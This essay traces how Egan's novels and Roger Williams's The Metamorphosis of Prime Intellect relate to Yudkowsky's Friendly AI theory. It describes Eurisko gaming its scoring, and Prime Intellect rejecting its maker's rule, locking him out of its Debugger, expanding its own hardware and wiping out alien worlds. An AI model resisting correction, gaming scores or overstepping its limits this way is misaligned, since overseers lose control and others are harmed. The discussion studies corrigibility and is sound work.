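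In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky also opposed evolving an AI, but his concern was the result, while Egan's was the victims along the way. Either objection would be sufficient alone. Blind evolution keeps only what the current test rewards. A program bred to win at chess would lose any feature that did not help it play, including any concern for people. Yudkowsky expected that enough computing power could produce a superintelligence this way, and that it would probably not be friendly.

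Peer, a poor Copy who stows away in Durham's universe, was once a man named David Hawthorne. He edits his memories and can change what he wants. His exoself, a program outside his mind, gives him new passions at random intervals. At one point he is a woodworker who has made 162,329 table legs and can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching two hundred thousand. Earlier he cared just as much about higher mathematics and comic opera. Eventually he stops believing that one real person lasts through all these changes, and Farnell argues that by then he has also given up being human.

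Peer is content after every change, so his contentment is no evidence that he chose well. Anyone who wants a machine to rewrite itself faces a similar problem. Yudkowsky traced that problem to Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat described in 1983, rather than to Permutation City. One of Eurisko's rules earned nearly the highest possible score by adding its own name to the list of discoverers of every valuable idea. Yudkowsky's word for this kind of cheating, "wireheading", comes from Larry Niven's fiction about people who run electric current into the pleasure centres of their brains. Yudkowsky did mention Peer's table legs in 2008, in his essays on "fun theory", which asks what would make a very long life worth living.

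### How Diaspora grows a mind

*Diaspora* (Egan, 1997) opens in 2975 in Konishi polis, a computer two hundred metres under the Siberian tundra that houses a community of software citizens. The first chapter, *Orphanogenesis*, describes how a parentless mind, later called Yatima, grows.

In *Diaspora*, an orphan grows from a mind seed, a string of a billion six-bit instruction codes, or about 750 megabytes. The founders of the polis translated the first seeds from human DNA. Some positions build the architecture that all citizens share, and only one code works at each. Others control traits such as temperament and allow many codes. Nobody has yet tried changing the remaining positions. A program called the conceptory, which is not conscious, gives an orphan random traits and also tries new codes at a thousand untried positions. The program usually cannot predict the outcome, because a reliable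 prediction would require every computation that the new mind would perform, which would amount to creating the mind.

Yudkowsky saw a version of this difficulty in a safety test he proposed in 2001, in which an AI would imagine how a damaged or hostile version of itself would behave. He warned that if the imagined version ran more or less on its own, it would pose the same threat as a real hostile AI. He did not credit Egan, and the point follows from the view that minds are computations.

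As the seed runs, it copies itself throughout the available memory. Each copy follows instructions that depend on its surroundings, much as cells in an embryo respond to chemical gradients. Networks form, and streams of meaningless pulses help remove the connections that don't work together. The young mind then browses a library. It learns to connect the image of a lion with the word, then to expect what lions do, and eventually to tell itself "Lion chasing antelope", though it still doesn't know that it exists.

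That changes when the orphan meets three citizens in a virtual square and notices a fourth figure that moves whenever the orphan intends to move. It builds a rough model of what each of the four believes. Its model of the fourth figure's beliefs duplicates its own beliefs, so the network drops the duplicate, and Yatima can say, "I know what I'm thinking." The conceptory has been checking the orphan against the polis's definition of self-awareness after every round of growth. On the 5,023rd check, the orphan passes and becomes a citizen.

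Up to that moment, the conceptory would have ended the process at the first sign of damage. Afterwards, no other software may touch Yatima's exoself, the protective shell around the mind, and only Yatima can reprogram it. The polis enforces this at its deepest level, so a citizen who goes mad may suffer for an extremely long time, too damaged to ask for help or even to choose death, and nobody can intervene.

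Citizens are free to edit their own values. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in Five Books' *Books by Greg Egan*, describes people who can decide to love mathematics for a while, or adopt a worldview and later shed it. They do this with "outlooks", programs that run in the exoself and hold a chosen set of values and tastes in place. An outlook keeps a citizen's values from drifting, but it can also remove any wish to switch it off. Yatima's friend Inoshiro turns to one for relief after a burst of gamma rays kills most of the biological humans the two had tried to warn. Yudkowsky thought Inoshiro was the book's only truly tragic figure. He said this had taken him over a year to work out, but he did not explain why he thought so.

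Nobody in Konishi uses this freedom to become a superintelligence. Anders Sandberg, a Swedish transhumanist, reviewed the book for the Extropians on 17 October 1997 in *Diaspora by Greg Egan* (Sandberg, 1997). He loved it ("WOW!!!") and went back to his old topology notes to follow the physics, but he found the characters "pretty human in many ways". He supposed this was because readers have to be able to identify with them. Yudkowsky added that a transhuman character would need a transhuman author.

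Another reason was that Egan doubted that minds far above the human kind are possible. In an interview with the magazine *Aurealis*, published online in 2009, he said that humans had already crossed the threshold that matters, abstract reasoning. He compared minds to computers. Given enough time and floppy disks, his 1988 Amiga could run any calculation that his 2008 iMac could, except where it had to respond to events in real time. Similarly, he thought that a patient human with a very large notebook could understand whatever a billion-year-old alien had to say. Hanson had made a similar argument against Vinge in 1998.

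### What the mailing lists took from Egan

In October 1997 Max More was choosing books for an Extropian reading list. He called Egan one of his favourite science-fiction writers and planned to include the story collection *Axiomatic*, but was "not so keen" on *Permutation City*. Yudkowsky, who had just turned eighteen, disagreed. On 12 October, in *Re: Extropian Principles reading list* (Yudkowsky, 1997), he quoted a scene in which Peer tears out his own beating heart to show that he is no longer human. He called the novel "Required reading", a rating he did not give even to Vinge's "True Names" and *Marooned in Realtime*. He admired the book for making uploading feel alien and for its speculation about the nature of reality, and did not mention any danger from AI.

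The same message is better evidence about another of Egan's novels, *Quarantine* (1992). Its detective hero, Nick Stavrianos, is forced to have a brain implant that makes him loyal to an organisation called the Ensemble. He and others with the implant cannot stop being loyal, but they reason that only people whose loyalty is certain are fit to decide what the true Ensemble is. They define it for themselves and stop obeying their bosses. Yudkowsky called the book a technical study of why nobody can control humans or Powers "by setting arbitrary goals to high levels". He thought the Three Laws were about as useful for controlling AIs as a telepathic jewel from an old space opera would be for talking to them.

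Egan's influence on the theory of machine goals is clearest in *Quarantine*, a detective story with no superintelligent machine. Yudkowsky's 1998 warning about goals like "serve humans", for which he credited Egan and Asimov, very probably drew on the novel, since its hero reinterprets the words of a goal imposed on him. Yudkowsky also recommended the novel in 2001 for its treatment of "Asimov-coercive" mind control.

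Yudkowsky was less enthusiastic about *Diaspora* in the 2001 list. He judged it "chiefly useful for dissipating future shock", the discomfort that his Shock Levels measured, and noted that no transhumans appear in it. Elsewhere in *Creating Friendly AI*, he argued against the future the novel depicts. He asked why Egan's polises are at peace, since being free, rich and immortal does not stop everybody from attacking, and one aggressor is enough to start a war. He argued that perfect defences would create a worse problem, because the rulers of one polis could create and torture trillions of minds and nobody outside could break in to stop them. He also did not think that many separate superintelligences, each running its own polis, would stay safe for long. He compared their arrival to turning over cards, where the ace of spades comes up sooner or later.

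His preferred answer was the "Sysop", a friendly superintelligence that would act as an operating system for all the matter in the solar system and stop anyone from harming anyone else. He left the final choice to the AI, which might find reasons to prefer something like Egan's separate polises. The Sysop is a much more drastic idea than anything in *Diaspora*, and he explained it by describing what Egan's society lacks.

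Yudkowsky openly took the word "Introdus" from the novel, where it means the mass movement of humans into the polises. He probably also got the pronouns "ve", "ver" and "vis" from Egan, who uses them for his citizens. *Creating Friendly AI* uses them for AIs throughout, and its glossary defines them as gender-neutral pronouns without crediting anyone. Sandberg's review had described Egan's usage to the Extropians, and Yudkowsky knew the novel well by 2001. However, no statement from him proves the connection, and similar pronouns are older than either writer's use of them.

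In 2009 he published a comic story, "The Finale of the Ultimate Meta Mega Crossover", that combines Vinge's fiction with Egan's. It shows how much he enjoyed both, but he wrote it long after forming his theory.

### Zendegi and the quarrel over influence

Egan's view of these readers was much less warm. His novel *Zendegi* (2010) makes fun of a project to build a benevolent superintelligence, and of a rich man named Nate Caplan who wants a scientist to upload him. The post that brought it to LessWrong, *Greg Egan disses stand-ins for Overcoming Bias, SIAI in new book*, quotes a reviewer who found the satire feeble, because Egan was too nice to be nasty and not a good enough mimic to mock. (Overcoming Bias was the blog where Yudkowsky and Hanson wrote, and SIAI was the Singularity Institute.)

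One amused commenter thought that *Permutation City* and *Diaspora* had probably helped inspire the institute's founders, and that Egan had therefore partly created his own monster. Another could not see how the novels had inspired them, because they contain almost no artificial intelligence of the kind the institute feared. A third replied that the ideas about AI came from Vinge, and that Egan had shown "how the place where SIAI wants to go can be inhabitable".

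Yudkowsky's 1997 message supports the third commenter, since it praises Egan's picture of life as software. Another commenter gave more direct evidence by quoting *Creating Friendly AI*, where Yudkowsky says that a passage from *Diaspora* "affected my entire train of thought about the Singularity". The commenter added that Yudkowsky had reacted to the passage as something that should not happen. The comment does not identify the passage, but the rule that leaves mad citizens to suffer without help would fit that description. So Egan influenced Yudkowsky partly by describing a future he wanted, but also by describing one he wanted to prevent.

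Readers had a good reply to Egan's belief that all reasoning minds are on an equal footing. Several pointed to the exception he had made for real time, since an enemy would not give humans a billion years and a notebook to work things out. Another noted that AIs with no deeper understanding than ours could still run millions of times faster, make huge numbers of copies of themselves and coordinate better than any human group. Vinge's locked-house argument depends only on speed, so Egan could be wrong about the danger even if he is right about what minds can understand.

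In 2011 a comment under Egan's name on the blog of the mathematical physicist John Baez accused Yudkowsky and Bostrom of inventing probabilities for "immensely unlikely scenarios" and adjusting the figures until their own projects looked more valuable than anything else a donor could support. Some LessWrong readers agreed that multiplying a huge benefit by a tiny probability is an unstable way to make decisions. Another replied that the probability need not be tiny, because people will keep trying to build AI, and a small chance of disaster every year adds up to near certainty if they go on for long enough. Egan's complaint is fair against anyone who relies on tiny probabilities, but he did not show that an AI disaster is that unlikely.

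## The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect: a machine that obeys the Three Laws

In Roger Williams's *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, a programmer named Lawrence spends ten years building computers that obey Asimov's Three Laws. Unlike anyone in the novels by Vinge and Egan, he sets out to choose a superintelligence's goals with care. The last of his computers obeys the laws so thoroughly that it eliminates death and danger, and also destroys life on every other inhabited world.

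### Lawrence's precautions

In *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, Williams introduces the laws at a public demonstration. A reporter asks Intellect 39, a portable model, which of two drowning men it would save. One is a convicted murderer a quarter of a mile from shore, and the other is Lawrence, twice as far out. The machine would save the murderer because it would be more likely to succeed, but it would also consider whether he was likely to kill again. Lawrence is proud of the answer because he never taught the machine the principle behind it, which is to help whoever will probably benefit most.

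The laws are built into the Global Association Table, a huge web of linked concepts that makes up most of an Intellect's mind and that the machine writes for itself as it learns. Lawrence can pick an entry and ask what it means, but he cannot read the table directly. He keeps his source code secret and expects that anybody who cut out the laws would be left with a machine unable to speak or reason. This protects his work from the armed forces, who would like the machine without the laws. It also means he cannot remove the First Law himself without starting again.

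A chip maker, ChipTec, then offers him processors that use the "Correlation Effect", a fictional quantum effect, to pass signals instantly over short distances. He plans to use ten million of them and names the resulting machine Prime Intellect. About a month after he switches it on, a man fires a rifle at Lawrence in a television studio, and the machine refuses to let him go back on stage, even when he threatens to order it. The First Law outranks the Second, so this is correct behaviour. Lawrence considers using his Debugger, a tool for inspecting and editing the table, to remove the link between live television and snipers, but he is too proud of the machine's first independent act to do it.

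### From one patient to every human being

ChipTec's managers decide to close the project within two months because a computer that will not kill is of no use to their military customers. Prime Intellect looks for something else valuable to offer them. Lawrence shows it the laboratory data on the Correlation Effect, and in less than a minute it works out a new physics that lets it move matter at will. It lifts a briefcase, drops it because it forgets to hold it up, and tries again. Then it teleports a military adviser named Mitchell to another building without asking him.

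After some long minutes of shock, Lawrence opens the Debugger and tries to add three rules:

- Altering a human being without permission is a serious violation of the First Law.
- So is interpreting the contents of a person's mind in order to understand or predict behaviour.
- So is using any technology to manipulate a person's surroundings without permission.

The machine accepts Lawrence's first two rules but rejects the third, because it conflicts with a First Law duty that the machine is already carrying out. In a hospital less than two kilometres away, it has found Caroline Hubert, who is 106, full of tumours and dying of a morphine overdose, and the First Law forbids it to let her come to harm through inaction. If Lawrence had spoken sooner, the machine would presumably have accepted the third rule too and, if it had interpreted that rule strictly, might have let Caroline die.

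Prime Intellect squeezes Caroline's heart, supplies its electrical rhythm, and removes first the morphine, molecule by molecule, and then the cancer. But it cannot watch over her and study medicine at the same time. One of its programs, which proposes new ideas, suggests that Prime Intellect use its control over matter to improve itself. It copies its circuits into a spare silicon crystal, and in about twenty minutes it has a metre-long block nearly ten times as powerful as the hardware that filled its original building. Then it reads a medical encyclopaedia and discovers that Caroline's underlying problem is old age, which will eventually kill everyone.

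Prime Intellect seeks more power in order to treat a patient, not out of ambition in the human sense. Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom later argued in general terms that almost any goal gives a capable machine a reason to acquire resources and improve itself. Williams had already arrived at a clear example in 1994 by working through his plot.

Lawrence's one remaining option is to trip the circuit breakers in the basement. He cannot bring himself to do it because he loves the machine, and he realises that he built it for glory and not to improve the world. Soon afterwards a colleague of Mitchell's orders a nuclear strike on the site, but Prime Intellect has already replaced every radioactive atom on Earth with a harmless one. It has also kept the reactors producing heat and adjusted the buoyancy of ships to account for the less dense material.

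Later, in what the characters call the Change, Prime Intellect rewrites the universe as stored data and keeps only the properties that matter to humans. Anyone who dies comes back immediately. It has also shut down all four hundred other worlds that had intelligent life, because their inhabitants might one day learn to do the same to humanity. Lawrence calls this "a very small risk of a very great harm". He had defined "human" to exclude aliens, so Prime Intellect gives their loss no weight. Egan accused AI theorists of multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous stakes, and Prime Intellect has to act on such calculations because the First Law sets no threshold below which it may ignore a danger.

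### How Caroline and Lawrence bring it down

Nearly six centuries later Caroline is young again and hates the world that saved her. She is a champion of a sport in which people contract to die painfully and the machine then revives them. Williams warns readers on the novel's front page that it contains graphic sexual violence. When Caroline learns about the aliens, she crosses an artificial ocean to confront Lawrence and finds that he controls almost nothing. The machine locked him out of the Debugger while it was treating her, and since then he has been able to look at its mind but not change it.

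In this chapter Williams has Prime Intellect calculate a ratio for each law, dividing the expected impact of acting by the expected impact of not acting. When the ratio falls below one, Prime Intellect has to act. The ratio for showing Lawrence the code it wrote during the Change is 1.065, so it refuses. The ratio for reversing the Change was once 37. It fell to about 12 when Caroline drove an old enemy, a nurse who had stolen her painkillers, permanently insane, and is now 4.6.

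Prime Intellect's weak point is its definition of "human". It first identified humans by their bodies and DNA, but it went on serving people after they turned themselves into animals or gave up bodies altogether. Lawrence thinks it now counts as human any mind that grew out of a human body and keeps giving it things to do. Caroline points out that this is circular, since the laws require it to serve humans and it recognises humans as those it serves.

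Prime Intellect is least sure about people who have had the pleasure centres of their brains stimulated and never want anything else. Lawrence's rule against reading minds does not prevent this. Prime Intellect is not allowed to work out what each neuron does, but a person can name the neurons one at a time and order it to stimulate them.

Caroline tells the machine that she has not been human since the Change, because a human needs something to struggle for. The ratio drops to 3.8. It keeps falling as she argues that victims such as the nurse can never recover (3.2), that more people will fall into the same trap and the machine will have to help them (2.8), and that, given unlimited time, everybody will (1.4). She concludes that the Change will cause more death than it prevented, and the ratio settles at 1.12. Lawrence says he agrees with her, which lowers it to 1.002. He then asks Prime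 Intellect to start stimulating his pleasure centre, and the ratio falls to 0.999.

The machine must now reverse the Change, but it lacks the resources to do so. Lawrence has already explained that such a conflict crashes the program that applies the law. The machine then assigns more processors to the problem, and those crash too, until none are left. This is the top copy of Prime Intellect, so there is no copy above it to restart it, as there would be for any other.

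Caroline's argument has a gap. If a person's chance of falling into the trap each year is fixed at *p*, the chance of avoiding it for *t* years is (1 − *p*)^*t*, which shrinks towards zero. But if people learn to avoid the trap, and the yearly chance falls fast enough, some of them may avoid it forever. She gives no reason to expect one outcome over the other, and a superintelligence like Prime Intellect ought to have noticed the gap. Williams partly excuses this oversight by having Lawrence remark that Prime Intellect's imagination is simpler than a human's.

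In the last chapter Caroline and Lawrence wake up naked and young on an Earth without any other people. They walk to the Ozarks, raise a family, grow old and die. The obvious reading is that the machine collapsed after putting back what it could. In *Prime Intellect and the Singularity*, an essay on the novel's website, Williams suggests that the machine may instead have staged the whole chapter to keep people happy, having learned that it "cannot rely entirely on what people think they need". Caroline and Lawrence would then wake up back inside it in "the unwritten Chapter 9". Williams says in *So what happend to the Transmigration?* that the unfinished sequel starts from that assumption.

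### Too late to shape the theory

In *Technical Background*, Williams dates his first outline to 1982. In that outline, people took a couple of thousand years to get from the first faster-than-light signals to control over the universe. He shortened this period when he wrote the novel in 1994, a year after Vinge's essay, which he does not seem to have known. He later wrote that people had coined the term "Singularity" since he finished the book. This is wrong, but it suggests that he first came across the word after finishing it.

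Only a few friends then read the manuscript. Williams says he never tried very hard to publish it, but Henrik Ingo reports numerous failed attempts in openlife.cc's *Stephen King, the tip model, and the job market*. The copyright notice on the novel's website is dated 2002, while the print edition's blurb, reproduced in FictionDB's *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, dates the free release to January 2003. Most likely Williams prepared the pages in late 2002 and readers found them in January. That February, loucura! gave the book eight out of ten in *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, a review on the technology site Slashdot. By April, Williams estimated that 5,000 to 10,000 people had finished the novel.

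The novel therefore had no part in the transhumanism of the 1990s or the founding of SL4, and *Creating Friendly AI* does not include it in its list of fiction. It later found readers in the field, including Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, who recommends it on his website, though this doesn't show that it changed his work.

The documented influence runs from the theorists to Williams. His undated essay on the Singularity discusses *Vanilla Sky*, a film released in December 2001, so it dates from about then or later. In it he writes about "seed AI", "supergoals" and "Friendliness", and one of his headings is "Fun Theory".

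### The case against the Three Laws

Williams uses this vocabulary to explain what goes wrong in his own plot. Prime Intellect does not separate short-term goals from supergoals, which define its reason for existing. It has no ethical system, only laws based on what humans want at the moment. Williams thinks this might be enough for a machine that has to pass for human in conversation, but not for one with godlike power. He also blames Lawrence for letting it get out of control when he could have stopped it, and says Lawrence's "real failure" was building a seed AI that prevents its maker from fixing what is wrong.

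Yudkowsky developed his case against the Three Laws independently of the novel, beginning with messages in 1997 and 1998 about imposed goals and how their meaning shifts. In 2001, *Creating Friendly AI* added that such safeguards assume a conflict in which the AI wants one thing and its makers hold it back.

The novel matches only some of Yudkowsky's fears. The meaning of "human" does drift, but Prime Intellect never resents the laws or looks for a way around them. Lawrence, its maker, compares them to a sex drive. The trouble arises because Prime Intellect still wholeheartedly wants what Lawrence specified after he has seen that the specification is wrong.

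Yudkowsky's proposed remedy suits this case better than his objection does. He wanted an AI to treat its current goals as an imperfect description of what its makers intended, and their corrections as evidence of that intent. Such a machine would treat Lawrence at the Debugger as a source of information, whereas Prime Intellect sees him as about to weaken its protection of human beings, so the First Law obliges it to stop him. Researchers now call a machine's willingness to accept correction "corrigibility", and they still don't know how to guarantee it. Yudkowsky's remedy also depends on the machine correctly judging whose corrections to trust, and when.

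Williams doubted the laws for a more practical reason. He thought people would have to raise a real AI through something like a human childhood, discovering what worked instead of designing it, and would not understand the result well enough to install Asimov's laws or read off their ratios. This was a good guess, since developers train today's language models on examples and feedback, and nobody can open one and build in a First Law as Lawrence does.

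The idea of a machine that protects people too much is older than either man's argument. In Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947), robots built to serve people and guard them from harm take away every risk and operate on the brains of those who are unhappy about it.

### Nothing left to do

Williams found the theory least convincing on the question of happiness, because even a machine that made no mistakes might leave people miserable. He argues that happiness is a state while life is a process, and that people enjoy solving a Rubik's Cube because it changes them. He had sat in casinos with card counters so skilled that they were bored while winning or losing tens of thousands of dollars an hour. Winning the first million had been an adventure, but winning the second was "just a grind".

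Williams also contrasts simple tools with modern technology. A hunter who makes a spear uses it to kill a deer, eats the deer, and eventually breaks the spear and needs another. A worker who turns hydraulic cylinders on a lathe may never see the crane they go into or the building the crane puts up. Williams sees modern technology as a set of projects that people hope to finish for good, and Prime Intellect as the last of them. He insists that he likes technology and would not want to join Caroline and Lawrence in the wilderness. He says he didn't push to publish the novel partly because, in 1994, he did not really agree with its gloomy point.

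Yudkowsky sketched his fun theory in 2002 and expanded it in essays of 2008 and 2009. He asked whether people who lived for a very long time would run out of worthwhile things to do. He thought they might if their minds stayed the same size, but that a growing mind would keep finding new problems to enjoy, including many that a smaller mind could not understand. He did agree with Williams that a puzzle loses its interest once you have fully understood it, and that people need real challenges met by their own efforts. In one essay he complains that the humans in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, who live among vastly superior machines, have little left to do that matters.

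The two writers disagree about whether growth can go on. Williams argues that immortal people who kept growing, in mind or in number, would eventually run out of room. In his novel, the universe can hold about 10^81 bits. A mind that began with 10^15 bits and doubled its memory every century would fill that universe by itself after about 219 doublings, or 22,000 years. Slower growth would last far longer, but people might stop noticing it. Neither writer shows how fast a life must improve to feel worth living.

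Williams's alternative is to make room by losing things, as now happens through decay and death. Immortal people would need some substitute, perhaps gradual forgetting or a periodic reset, and he expects they would dislike any version that worked. The machine could instead rewire them to be content with an unchanging life, but he thinks this has already happened to the people stimulating their pleasure centres, and that those people no longer exist.
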